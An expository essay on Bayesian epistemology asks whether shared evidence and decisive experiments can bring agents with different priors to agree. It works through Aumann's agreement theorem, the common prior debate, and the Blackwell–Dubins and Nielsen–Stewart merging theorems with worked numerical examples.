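# Can Decisive Experiments Settle Disagreements Between Bayesians with Different Priors?

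## How two people can share evidence and still disagree

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how a reasonable person should hold and change beliefs. A person assigns each claim a probability between 0 and 1 and uses Bayes' rule to revise it on learning something new. The rule determines how much the evidence should change the probability, but not what the probability should be at the start. So two people can apply the rule correctly to the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different probabilities.

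In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue against the thesis that "Rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve disagreements". Many people find the thesis intuitive. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online discussion, describes a natural intuition that dialogue leads to common evidence and common evidence to agreement. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest examples, though, the evidence is whatever happens to arrive, such as the results of two primary elections. People who disagree can often design a large experiment whose outcomes bear heavily on the dispute. Whether that would bring them together is a narrower question, and answering it takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

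### Ann and Bo

Ann and Bo disagree about how often a device works. Under hypothesis H1 it succeeds in 60% of trials, and under H0 in 50%, no better than a coin toss. Both accept that one of these two rates is correct and that the outcome of one trial has no influence on the next. (A real device might succeed 55% of the time. If Ann and Bo had not ruled that out, their odds would compare only the two hypotheses on the table, and an unlisted third might do better than either.)

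A person's *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence in question. Ann's and Bo's priors are easiest to handle as *odds*, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Ann's odds on H1 are 100:1 and Bo's are 1:100. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so Ann gives H1 a probability of 100/101, about 99%, and Bo gives it 1/101, about 1%. Ann may have worked with similar devices, and Bo may have seen several such claims fail, but the arithmetic is the same wherever their priors came from.

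The *likelihood* of a result under a hypothesis is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true. A single success has a likelihood of 0.6 under H1 and 0.5 under H0. Readers new to the subject often confuse likelihood with the probability of the hypothesis itself. Ann and Bo can agree on both likelihoods and still disagree about whether H1 is true.

Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*. For a success it is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so a success is slightly more likely if H1 is right. For a failure it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Because the trials are independent, the ratios multiply. If the device succeeds 60 times in 100 trials, the likelihood ratio for the whole run is 1.2 to the power 60 times 0.8 to the power 40, or about 7.5. That is modest for a hundred trials that came out exactly as expected under H1, because 60% and 50% are close together.

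### Bayes's rule in odds form

In its basic form, Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The upright bar means "given". The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence whichever hypothesis is true. It depends on the prior, so Ann and Bo, who expect different numbers of successes, will disagree about it. But write the rule once for H1 and once for H0, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels:

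P(H1 | E) / P(H0 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

The new odds are the likelihood ratio times the old odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, people who agree on the likelihoods can therefore end up with different odds only if their prior odds differed.

Sixty successes in a hundred therefore move Ann's odds from 100:1 to about 750:1, and her probability from 99.0% to 99.87%. They move Bo's odds from 1:100 to 7.5:100, and his probability from 1% to about 7%.

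Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good writes that the final log-odds equal "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence". With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds. Ann starts 6.6 bits in favour of H1 and Bo starts 6.6 bits against it. The hundred trials move each of them 2.9 bits towards H1.

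Good learned the idea from Alan Turing, with whom he broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Turing used base 10 logarithms and named his unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where a printer produced the stationery for the work. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. One trial of Ann and Bo's device is worth about a deciban if it fails and a little less if it succeeds, so neither of them would notice a change in their confidence after seeing it work once, and they have to count the results.

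### The ratio that never changes

Suppose Ann and Bo accept the same likelihood ratio for every result they see. Ann starts with odds of 100 and Bo with odds of 1/100, so Ann's odds are 10,000 times Bo's. Each result multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so Ann's odds stay 10,000 times Bo's however many results they see. On a log scale, the gap stays at 13.3 bits.

Their probabilities behave quite differently.

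| Likelihood ratio for H1 | Ann's odds | Ann's probability | Bo's odds | Bo's probability | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 100:1 | 99.0% | 1:100 | 1.0% | 98 |
| 10 | 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 1:10 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 1:1 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,900 | 190,000:1 | 99.9995% | 19:1 | 95% | 5 |

A ratio of 10 leaves Bo still strongly doubtful. A ratio of 100 brings him to even odds, and 1,900 takes him to 95%. Ann's belief barely changes because she was already nearly certain. If the evidence instead favours H0 by 1,900 to 1, Ann drops to 5% and Bo's belief barely changes.

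With Bo at 95% and Ann at 99.9995%, most people would say that they now agree, and for most purposes they do. But Bo still sees a one in twenty chance that H1 is false, while Ann sees about one in 190,000. An insurer selling cover against H1's being false could charge Bo a price that Ann would refuse. In what follows, "agreement" means that both people have passed a confidence level in the same hypothesis that they set beforehand. Their probabilities need not be equal, and for Ann and Bo they never quite are.

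The constant ratio is also why people who want to combine what they know should exchange likelihood ratios. Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, imagine Jane and James, who both start 20% confident that a coin is of an unfair kind that lands heads three times in four. Each flips it five times in private, after which Jane is 65% confident that it is unfair and James 39%. Jane must have seen five heads, for a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, and James four heads and a tail, for about 2.5. The product of these ratios is about 19, which raises the shared prior odds of 1:4 to nearly 5:1, or 83%. That is higher than either of them had reached alone, whereas averaging their posteriors would give about 52%.

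Jane and James could reconstruct each other's evidence because each knew the other's prior. If Ann announces that she is 99.9% sure, a listener who does not know where she started cannot tell whether she has seen a great deal or next to nothing. If she reports a result ten times as probable under H1 as under H0, Bo can use that at once, whatever he thinks of her opinions. (He must check that he has not already counted the same trials himself.)

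### Two sceptics

Ann and Bo started equally far from even odds, on opposite sides. For two people whose odds differ by a factor of 10,000, that is where their probabilities are furthest apart, so any evidence they both accept, in either direction, narrows the gap from the start.

Bo and a harder sceptic, Cy, move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Bo's prior odds on H1 are 1:100, as before, and Cy's are 1:10,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 1% and 0.01%, so the two start about one percentage point apart, and a survey would record them both as people who think the device does nothing. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 then raises Bo to 50% and Cy to about 1%, which widens the gap to about 49 points.

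Neither has made a mistake, and both have moved in the same direction. Bo's odds were 100 times Cy's and still are. Near zero, even a large ratio between odds makes little difference in probability, so the two sceptics' disagreement was hard to see until the evidence arrived. With ten times as much support (a ratio of 1,000), the gap is wider, and Bo is at 91% and Cy at 9%. It narrows only when the evidence is much stronger. At a ratio of a million, Bo is at 99.99% and Cy at 99%, one point apart again.

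The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an HIV blood test that comes out positive in 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If the patient belongs to a group in which 10% are infected, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 69%. If the group's rate is one in a thousand, the same result raises it only to 2%. Two doctors who placed the same patient in these different groups would both raise their estimates, but the gap between them would grow from about 10 percentage points to 67.

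The cognitive scientists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp proved in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* that if there are only two hypotheses, and two people agree on how probable each makes the data, the data cannot raise one person's confidence in a hypothesis and lower the other's. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, both people multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so both people's odds rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. The gap between their probabilities can still widen as they move in the same direction, so a widening gap is weak evidence that either has reasoned badly. Two people who move in opposite directions are harder to explain, because they must disagree about something besides H1.

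### What else a prior contains

When two people disagree about a likelihood ratio, it is usually because they disagree about a background assumption. To predict what they will see if the device succeeds 60% of the time, Ann and Bo need further assumptions, such as that the counter recording the successes works. Their priors cover these assumptions too, so they may disagree about the counter as well as the device. If they do, their likelihood ratios will differ even if both calculate perfectly.

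Suppose Ann trusts the counter completely. Bo thinks there is an even chance, whichever hypothesis is true, that it has a fault and logs one failure in five as a success. With the fault, a device that works half the time (H0) would show 60% successes on average, and one that works 60% of the time (H1) would show 68%. Now the counter reads 60 out of 100. For Ann this is the result from before, with a likelihood ratio of 7.5. Bo can explain the reading well by either H1 with a sound counter or H0 with a faulty one. Under each hypothesis, he averages the likelihood of the reading over the two states of the counter, weighting them equally, and he gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

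The same reading multiplies Ann's odds on H1 by 7.5 and barely changes Bo's, so her odds go from 10,000 times his to about 68,000 times his. If Bo had been sure of the fault, the reading would have divided his odds by about four, and his odds and Ann's would have moved in opposite directions, a pattern psychologists call polarization.

How much damage this does depends on how common it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a science whose members differ widely over what their theories predict, so that each reads a result as support for a different theory. It concludes that this would make "a shambles" of the science's claim to be objective. A later revision of the entry gives a more hopeful view of cases like the counter, since background assumptions can be tested like any others. Ann and Bo could feed the counter a hundred known failures and see how many it logs as successes. But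 that experiment would have its own background assumptions, and they would have to agree on those too.

### The argument for a decisive experiment

When Ann and Bo have the same likelihoods, there is some reason to expect experiments to settle their disagreement. A likelihood ratio of 1,900 in favor of either hypothesis is enough to make both of them at least 95% confident in it. Each trial adds, on average, a little weight to the true hypothesis, so enough trials will very probably produce a ratio that large. Luck can still mislead them, so the conclusion below includes "very probably". The argument for settling disagreements by experiment is as follows.

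1. Neither side gives the truth probability zero. (Zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.)
2. Some experiment that the two sides could actually carry out discriminates between the hypotheses, meaning that the hypotheses assign different probabilities to its outcomes, and it is large enough. For a difference as small as 60% against 50%, that means hundreds of trials at the least.
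3. Both sides agree on what each hypothesis predicts, including whatever they must assume about counters and the like.
4. Both are willing to run the experiment.
5. Both trust the report of what happened.

Therefore, both sides will very probably end up agreeing.

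## Whether rational people with the same evidence can have different priors

The argument for a decisive experiment depends on the assumption that Ann and Bo can both be reasonable when one gives H1 a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Many economists and some philosophers would deny this. They think a body of evidence determines one rational probability for each claim, so two people with the same evidence but different probabilities cannot both be rational. On this view, Ann and Bo should look for the mistake, and might not need to run any trials.

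The answer depends largely on whether "prior" means a belief held before the trials or before any evidence at all. Ann's and Bo's priors are what they believed before the trials, so they may already reflect different evidence about such devices. In Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, people who start life with the same probabilities and have different experiences do "not really have different priors, just different posteriors" (probabilities after seeing evidence). If Ann and Bo are like that, neither has made a mistake, and they should pool what they know by exchanging likelihood ratios. The hard case is when they have pooled all their evidence and still disagree.

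### Aumann's agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved the best-known result in this area in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The two people may have seen different things, and they need not tell each other what they saw. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (1998), in *Agreeing to disagree*, imagine a card from an ordinary pack. One person saw that it was red and the other saw that it was a heart, so the first raises her probability that it is the Queen of Hearts from 1/52 to 1/26, and the second goes from 1/52 to 1/13. These two probabilities cannot be common knowledge. If each knows whether the other saw the colour or the suit, then when the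 second person says "one in thirteen", the first can infer that the card is a heart, because the second would have said "zero" if it were a diamond. She then moves to 1/13 as well.

Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Take four cards, numbered 1 to 4, of which 1 and 4 are red. Someone draws card 1. Dee learns only that the card is 1 or 2, so she gives red a probability of 1/2. Eli learns only that it is not 4, so he gives red 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Eli thinks the card might be 3. If it were, Dee would think it might be 4, and she could not tell whether Eli's probability was 1/3 or 1. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge.

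Eli speaks first and says "a third", so everyone learns that the card is not 4. If the card were 3, Dee would now know it and would say "zero". She says "a half" instead, so Eli rules out 3, is left with 1 or 2, and says "a half" too.

The proof starts from the fact that Dee has the same posterior, *p*, in every possibility left open by what is common knowledge between her and Eli, because otherwise her posterior would not be common knowledge. Conditioning her prior on only the common knowledge gives an average of these posteriors, which is also *p*. By the same reasoning, conditioning Eli's prior on the common knowledge gives his posterior, *q*. They have the same prior and condition it on the same thing, so *p* = *q*.

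With different priors, the last step fails, because Ann's and Bo's priors, conditioned on the same common knowledge, can yield 99% and 1%. If Ann knows Bo's prior and has seen everything he has, she learns nothing about the device from hearing his 1%, since she could have calculated it herself. The theorem therefore cannot show that Ann or Bo is irrational without a separate argument that their priors ought to be the same.

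That argument matters a great deal because the theorem still holds when most of its other conditions are relaxed. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson review the extensions in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). If two people are very confident, but not certain, of what each other thinks, their estimates can differ only a little. They also should not be able to predict the direction of a disagreement. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary should not be able to predict that John's next estimate will be above three. Real people usually can make such predictions. So if rational people must share a prior, someone is making a mistake in a great many ordinary disagreements.

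### Arguments for a common prior

The game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs should differ only because their information does. Aumann defended the same view, which economists call the common prior assumption. Cowen and Hanson illustrate its appeal with a trial. If two jurors heard the same evidence and reached different verdicts because of a personal trait unrelated to the crime, a defendant would have reason to complain.

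The jurors illustrate what people want from rational belief, but they do not show that people can have it. A stronger argument uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if H1 is true. Bo will sell one for 2p and Ann will buy one for 98p, so a bookmaker who trades with both makes 96p whatever the device does. Statisticians have long used such guaranteed losses to argue that one person's probabilities must obey the usual laws, and Cowen and Hanson note that the argument extends to groups. But here the loss falls on Ann and Bo combined. Each expects to profit, and one of them will, so the group argument applies only to people who pool their money.

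Cowen and Hanson also ask what happens if any prior is as rational as any other. Ann could then have different priors on Monday and Tuesday, and almost any sequence of opinions would count as rational. Most people therefore want a person to keep one prior for life. Cowen and Hanson argue that if Tuesday's Ann must share Monday's prior because she descends from Monday's Ann, then children must share their parents' priors, and all humans must share one prior because they have a common ancestor. But descent is a weak reason for sharing a prior. Monday's Ann and Tuesday's Ann share the same money, which is a better reason, and it does not apply to Ann and Bo.

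Their main charge, though, is that typical disagreements are dishonest, meaning that the people involved break standards of rationality that they apply to others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise this sort of self-flattery in others. If everyone's prior includes the belief "I reason better than most", people will tend to keep their first impressions, even when those came from their mood or the way someone framed the question.

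This is a plausible account of many arguments about politics, but it does not settle whether priors may differ, which Cowen and Hanson deliberately leave open. The criticism applies to Ann only if her 99% rests on a high opinion of her own judgement and she would object to Bo doing the same.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to show directly that priors should be common. Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and you learn that an experimenter adjusted your brain to give you odd beliefs. You should probably give up that conviction. Hanson asks why anyone should be happier with a prior they got through the luck of genetic inheritance.

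In a standard model everyone is certain of everyone's prior, so nobody can ask how it might have been otherwise. Hanson adds an earlier stage at which Ann does not yet know which priors she and Bo will get. Her beliefs at that stage are her *pre-prior*. He then imposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality:

q(E | Ann's prior is p and Bo's is r) = p(E)

Ann's pre-prior q, conditioned on who got which prior, must give any event E the same probability as her prior does.

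For H1, this means that Ann's pre-prior must assign 99% given that she got a prior of 99% and Bo got 1%, and 1% given that they got each other's priors. Suppose Ann thinks that genes and upbringing determine people's priors independently of whether the device works, and that she and Bo could have got each other's priors. Then learning who got which prior gives her no evidence about the device, so the two figures must be equal. They are not, so she has to give something up.

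If Ann keeps her 99%, she must believe that she would have believed in the device only where it was more likely to work. She must also believe that Bo's prior gives no information about the device beyond what hers gives. Bo must believe the same with the roles reversed, so they disagree about where their priors came from. Hanson thinks such beliefs are hard to reconcile with genetics, because siblings get their genes at random and a gene for optimism does not turn up more often in situations where optimism is correct. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he sums up what someone like Ann has to believe as "my prior had special origins".

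The derivation is sound, so the argument depends on the condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (abramdemski, 2018) discusses an example Wei Dai used to test it. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect other coins to land heads two times in three or one time in three. Pre-rationality requires heads to be more likely in the cases where the robot received the higher figure. The robot knows that the programmer's coin has no such connection with the others, so it fails the condition without breaking any law of probability. Pre-rationality is therefore an additional requirement, which someone who accepts only Bayes's rule can reject.

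Refusing it is uncomfortable, because the robot then keeps betting on an expectation that it knows came from a coin toss. abramdemski shares Hanson's unease and adds the case of a robot whose memory is sometimes altered by cosmic rays. That robot surely should repair a belief when it finds signs of a hit. But he doubts that a rule about pre-priors can constrain an agent without a pre-prior. Hanson replies that we shouldn't expect a complete recipe for rationality, but can still find constraints one at a time.

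Hanson's argument also leaves a gap because it does not require Ann's pre-prior to match Bo's. Suppose both accept that their genes have nothing to do with the device, and both remove the genes' influence from their opinions. Ann is left with the probability her pre-prior gave H1, say 70%, and Bo with the probability his gave it, say 20%. Each now meets Hanson's condition, because each would have reached the same figure whichever genes they had inherited. They still disagree about the device, even though they agree about the genetics. Hanson could ask where the 70% came from, and the same argument would then apply to whatever produced it. Each round removes the influence of a chance factor that someone has noticed, but no round determines what probability should remain. The argument therefore makes a good case for discounting a difference that both people trace to chance, but a much weaker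 case for a single prior.

### Subjective Bayesians and permissivists

Leonard Savage, the main founder of the subjective school, saw no need for everyone to have the same prior. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) reports that he thought reasonable people with the same evidence can differ in how sure they are of a claim. The same paper notes that Aumann himself acknowledged in 1987 that the common prior assumption does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. The economist Stephen Morris found it odd to let people have their own beliefs and then assume those beliefs are all equal.

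The common prior assumption rules out some combinations of beliefs. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) reduces whether a group's beliefs could have come from one prior to a system of equations, which sometimes has no solution. It has none for Ann and Bo, because they share all their evidence and one probability would have to equal both 100/101 and 1/101.

Subjective Bayesians can also ask their opponents to name the correct prior. An obvious rule is to give every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If they are "the device works" and "the device does nothing", then "does nothing" gets a half. If they are success rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, where 50% means the device does nothing, then "does nothing" gets a quarter.

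Philosophers debate the same issue, though not always in terms of probabilities. The *uniqueness thesis* holds that two people with the same total evidence cannot both be fully rational if they have different attitudes to a claim. Permissivists deny it. Roger White, who defends uniqueness, imagines a juror who thinks the evidence permits either verdict. A pill that implants one of the two beliefs at random would also give the juror a permissible belief, so White asks why the juror should bother to weigh the evidence. He thinks permissivists cannot explain why weighing it would be a better way to reach the truth than taking the pill.

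Miriam Schoenfield's reply is that people have different standards for assessing evidence, and that each person regards her own standards as the better guide to the truth. The pill might leave the juror with a belief that her own standards mark as probably false, so she has a reason to refuse it. (Different standards do not excuse everything. As Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out, the usual Bayesian assumptions make it irrational to expect one's own opinion to drift in a predictable direction, whatever one's standards.)

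Arithmetic supports this reply, but only up to a point. Suppose we score a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if H1 is true and 0 if it is false. With a probability of 99%, Ann expects an error of about 0.01 from her own figure and 0.97 from Bo's. Bo expects the reverse. So each has a reason, by their own lights, not to switch. But a person whose prior was implanted by an experimenter would also find that the calculation favored their own prior. The dispute is over whether people may trust their own starting point without independent grounds for it. Hanson and White think not, while permissivists answer that everyone, including defenders of uniqueness, has to start from some prior.

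### Sharing a prior and still disagreeing

Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors, since people who had them could never publicly disagree, and people publicly disagree all the time. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blocks this inference in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* by pointing out that the proof needs four more things to be common knowledge: which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes's rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Weakening any one of these assumptions allows counterexamples.

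In the simplest example, the world is in one of six states, numbered 1 to 6, and two people called Evens and Odds each give a probability that the number is even. Evens learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number. She gives every state the same prior probability, so her answer is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the number is in 1–3 or 4–6. If it is in 1–3, he has the same prior as Evens and answers 1/3, since only 2 is even. If it were in 4–6, he would have a different prior, with 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others, and his answer would again be 1/3 (2/9 divided by 6/9).

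So both know in advance that Evens will say 1/2 and Odds 1/3, and these answers are common knowledge. Suppose the true state is 1. Then the two have the same prior and both update correctly, but they still disagree. If Odds had been certain to use the equal prior, he would have answered 1/3 in the lower half and 2/3 in the upper half, and Evens would have learned something from it. Since she already knows he will say 1/3, she learns nothing from his answer. Lederman has another example in which it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, though not which one, and their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2.

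Lederman admits that these small examples feel artificial, but the uncertainty behind them is ordinary, since a sensible physicist can be unsure what probability an ideal reasoner would give to a speculative theory. The examples show that public disagreement does not refute a common prior. But the people in them have different private information, so they do not help a defender of uniqueness excuse Ann and Bo's disagreement once Ann and Bo have pooled all their information. If Ann and Bo had the same prior and updated correctly on the same total evidence, they would have to give the same answer.

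### What an experiment is for

If uniqueness is true, Ann and Bo's disagreement after pooling their evidence proves that at least one of them made a mistake, and the experiment helps to show whose figure was wrong. Suppose the right figure for H1 was either Ann's or Bo's, and the trials establish that H1 is true. That result was 100 times as probable if Ann's figure was the right one, so it multiplies the odds that hers was right by 100. Bo's 1% may still have been correct, since things with a probability of 1% do happen. The experiment is also more practical than a search for the error, because nobody has a method for calculating the one rational prior.

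On a permissivist view, Ann's and Bo's priors may both be reasonable. If the trials take Bo from 1% to 95%, he has learned something about the device, but he need not conclude that his prior was unreasonable. Once he and Ann have run out of arguments about their priors, new evidence is the main thing that can bring them to agree, and there are theorems on when enough of it will do so in the long run.

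Permissivism makes it harder for experiments to settle disagreements, because experiments work best when both sides accept the same likelihoods. Hanson notes that modellers usually assume shared likelihoods even when they let other parts of the prior vary. A permissivist needs a reason to let those other parts vary but not the likelihoods. If rational people may differ over H1, they may presumably also differ over whether the counter has a fault, and then the same result no longer changes their odds by the same factor.

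## What the long-run agreement theorems guarantee

Suppose that Ann and Bo are both reasonable, accept the same likelihoods and can watch the device for as long as they like. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result about two such people in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". "Not too opinionated" corresponds to the first premise of the argument for a decisive experiment, that neither side gives the truth probability zero, but the exact condition is more demanding than that premise sounds.

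### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

If the trials go on forever, Ann and Bo each have a probability for every event in that endless run, from "the next trial succeeds" to "exactly half of all trials succeed in the long run". We call Ann's probabilities A and Bo's B.

A is *absolutely continuous* with respect to B, written A ≪ B, if Ann gives probability zero to every event E to which Bo gives zero:

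B(E) = 0 implies A(E) = 0

The condition means that Bo has not ruled out anything Ann thinks has a chance. It has little to do with how far apart their probabilities are. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, it can hold when one person gives an event 99% and the other 1%, and it fails when one gives an event one in a million and the other gives it zero.

The *total variation distance* between A and B is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event:

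d(A, B) = the largest value of |A(E) − B(E)| over all events E

(Strictly, it is the least upper bound.) It is 0 if Ann and Bo agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something the other gives probability 0.

Now let both condition on the same results x₁, x₂ and so on. The theorem is that if A ≪ B, then with A-probability 1

d(A(· | x₁…xₙ), B(· | x₁…xₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞

The dot stands for any future event. Ann is therefore certain that her forecasts and Bo's will converge for every question about future trials. If B ≪ A as well, Bo is also certain of this.

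The dispute about the device meets the condition in both directions, because each side gives both success rates a positive probability. An endless run of trials would reveal which rate is correct, so H1 is the event they disagree about most, and the distance is the gap between their probabilities for it.

The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that Ann and Bo gave to the record so far:

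Zₙ = A(x₁…xₙ) / B(x₁…xₙ)

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the argument in three steps. First, Zₙ is a fair game under Bo's probabilities, meaning that his expectation of its next value always equals its present value. A fair game that cannot go below zero eventually settles at some limit Z, and absolute continuity makes Ann certain that this limit is finite and above zero. For the device, Z is 100 if the rate is 60% and 1/100 if it is 50%. Second, multiplying Bo's probability for each possible future by Z/Zₙ, using the value of Z that future would produce, gives Ann's forecast. Third, once Zₙ has nearly settled, this multiplier is close to 1 in almost every future still possible, so the two forecasts are almost the same. If they still differed greatly, future results could move the ratio a long way, so it would not have nearly settled.

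Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, credit Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer with proving that absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of merging.

### A coin that may be exactly fair

Now suppose Ann and Bo disagree about a coin instead. Ann is certain that it is exactly fair. Bo has no idea of its bias, so he spreads his probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Neither has ruled out any finite sequence of tosses, and Bo seems very open-minded.

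After *n* tosses with *k* heads, Bo's probability that the next toss lands heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin is fair, this approaches 50%, which is Ann's forecast throughout. Yet they never agree on whether the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half. Ann gives this probability 1. Bo gives it probability 0 because he has spread his probability over a continuum of frequencies, with none on any single value. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, so their probabilities for this hypothesis still differ by 1 however many tosses they see.

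Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several senses in which two people's opinions can merge. In *strong merging*, the sense used in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the two people come to agree about every event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. In *weak merging*, they come to agree about any fixed number of coming tosses. If the coin is fair, Ann and Bo merge weakly but not strongly. Weak merging requires less than absolute continuity. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* showed that, roughly, two people merge weakly at almost all times if one person's prior is spread around the other's, as Bo's is around Ann's.

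Even when opinions eventually merge strongly, forecasts for the next toss converge much sooner. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially expected 11% heads and an optimist who expected 89%, both with smooth priors, watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were about one percentage point apart. The total variation distance between their beliefs had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagreed about whether the long-run frequency was a little above or a little below 64%.

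Weak merging is enough for most purposes. A casino that wants to use the coin doesn't need its frequency of heads to be exactly one half. If Ann and Bo ask instead whether the frequency lies between 49% and 51%, evidence can persuade Bo. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, he gives that a probability of about 95%, and Ann gives it 100%. Two people who want an experiment to settle their dispute can often avoid a permanent deadlock by stating their hypotheses as ranges.

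### Hypotheses that make the same predictions

The disagreement that remained in the coin dispute was about the tosses, but two people can also agree about every toss there will ever be and still disagree about something else. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives an example. Someone tosses a coin that is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, and we must work out from the results which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. We can learn the bias from the tosses but never the denomination, because a nickel and a dime with the same bias give every sequence of tosses the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, however many tosses we see.

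If Ann starts 90% sure that the coin is a nickel and Bo starts 10% sure, they stay at 90% and 10%. This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which concerns events that the evidence eventually settles. Nielsen and Stewart make this assumption explicit by requiring the evidence to be "complete". Opinions about observations can therefore merge without agreement about the hypotheses behind them. The second premise of the argument for a decisive experiment rules out such cases by requiring an experiment that discriminates between the hypotheses.

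### Consensus or polarization

Bo could have avoided his deadlock with Ann by giving a small probability, say 1%, to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair, and spreading the other 99% evenly as before. Ann's probabilities would then be absolutely continuous with respect to his, and she could be certain that their probabilities would merge. But evidence for an exact value builds up slowly. If 10,000 tosses gave exactly 5,000 heads, the result would be about 80 times as probable on a fair coin as on Bo's even spread, and his 1% would rise only to about 45%.

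Bo himself has less reason to expect agreement, since he is 99% sure that the coin is not fair. Nielsen and Stewart's main theorem, the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, covers cases like his. Split Bo's probabilities into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's and a part that lies entirely on events to which she gives zero:

B = δB₁ + (1 − δ)B₂

Here δ is 0.01, B₁ is the fair coin and B₂ is the even spread. Under the law, Bo must give probability δ to merging with Ann and 1 − δ to the distance between their opinions going to 1. He cannot coherently give positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6 or going up and down forever. The proof treats Bo's opinion as the result of a lottery. With probability δ he draws B₁, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Otherwise he draws B₂, and then some event has probability 1 under B₂ and probability 0 for Ann, and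 conditioning changes neither probability.

Nielsen and Stewart relax absolute continuity only for events that depend on infinitely many results. They still require that Ann has not ruled out any finite record that Bo thinks possible. Since this small change makes permanent disagreement possible again, they regard the classic theorem as largely an artifact of its assumption. They also deny that rationality requires the assumption. If Ann had been certain that the bias was 0.5137, Bo would have needed to give that exact number positive probability, and no prior can do this for every number between 0 and 1. The philosopher John Earman suggested that shared decisions about what gets zero probability might help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make scientists in one community meet the assumption by definition, leaving open whether real scientists meet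 it.

The law is less alarming than its name suggests, because "polarization" means only that the total variation distance tends to 1, whether or not the two people move in opposite directions. With Bo's original prior, Ann is certain of polarization in this sense, but equally certain that their forecasts for the next toss will converge. The law also shows that a small breach of absolute continuity lowers the probability of merging only slightly. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, imagines two forecasters who agree perfectly, except that each gives a one in a million chance to an event the other gives zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to them in either direction, but under Nielsen and Stewart's law each should be 99.9999% sure that they will merge.

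### Betting against both forecasters

Vovk's own result requires neither absolute continuity nor Bayesian forecasters. He imagines a third player, Sceptic, who bets against two forecasters at the odds implied by their own probabilities. Sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each and may never go into debt. Becoming very rich at a forecaster's expense discredits that forecaster. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy that ensures that either the two forecasts converge in total variation or his winnings against at least one of the forecasters grow without limit. This holds for every possible sequence of results, whereas the Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds with probability 1 according to one of the parties.

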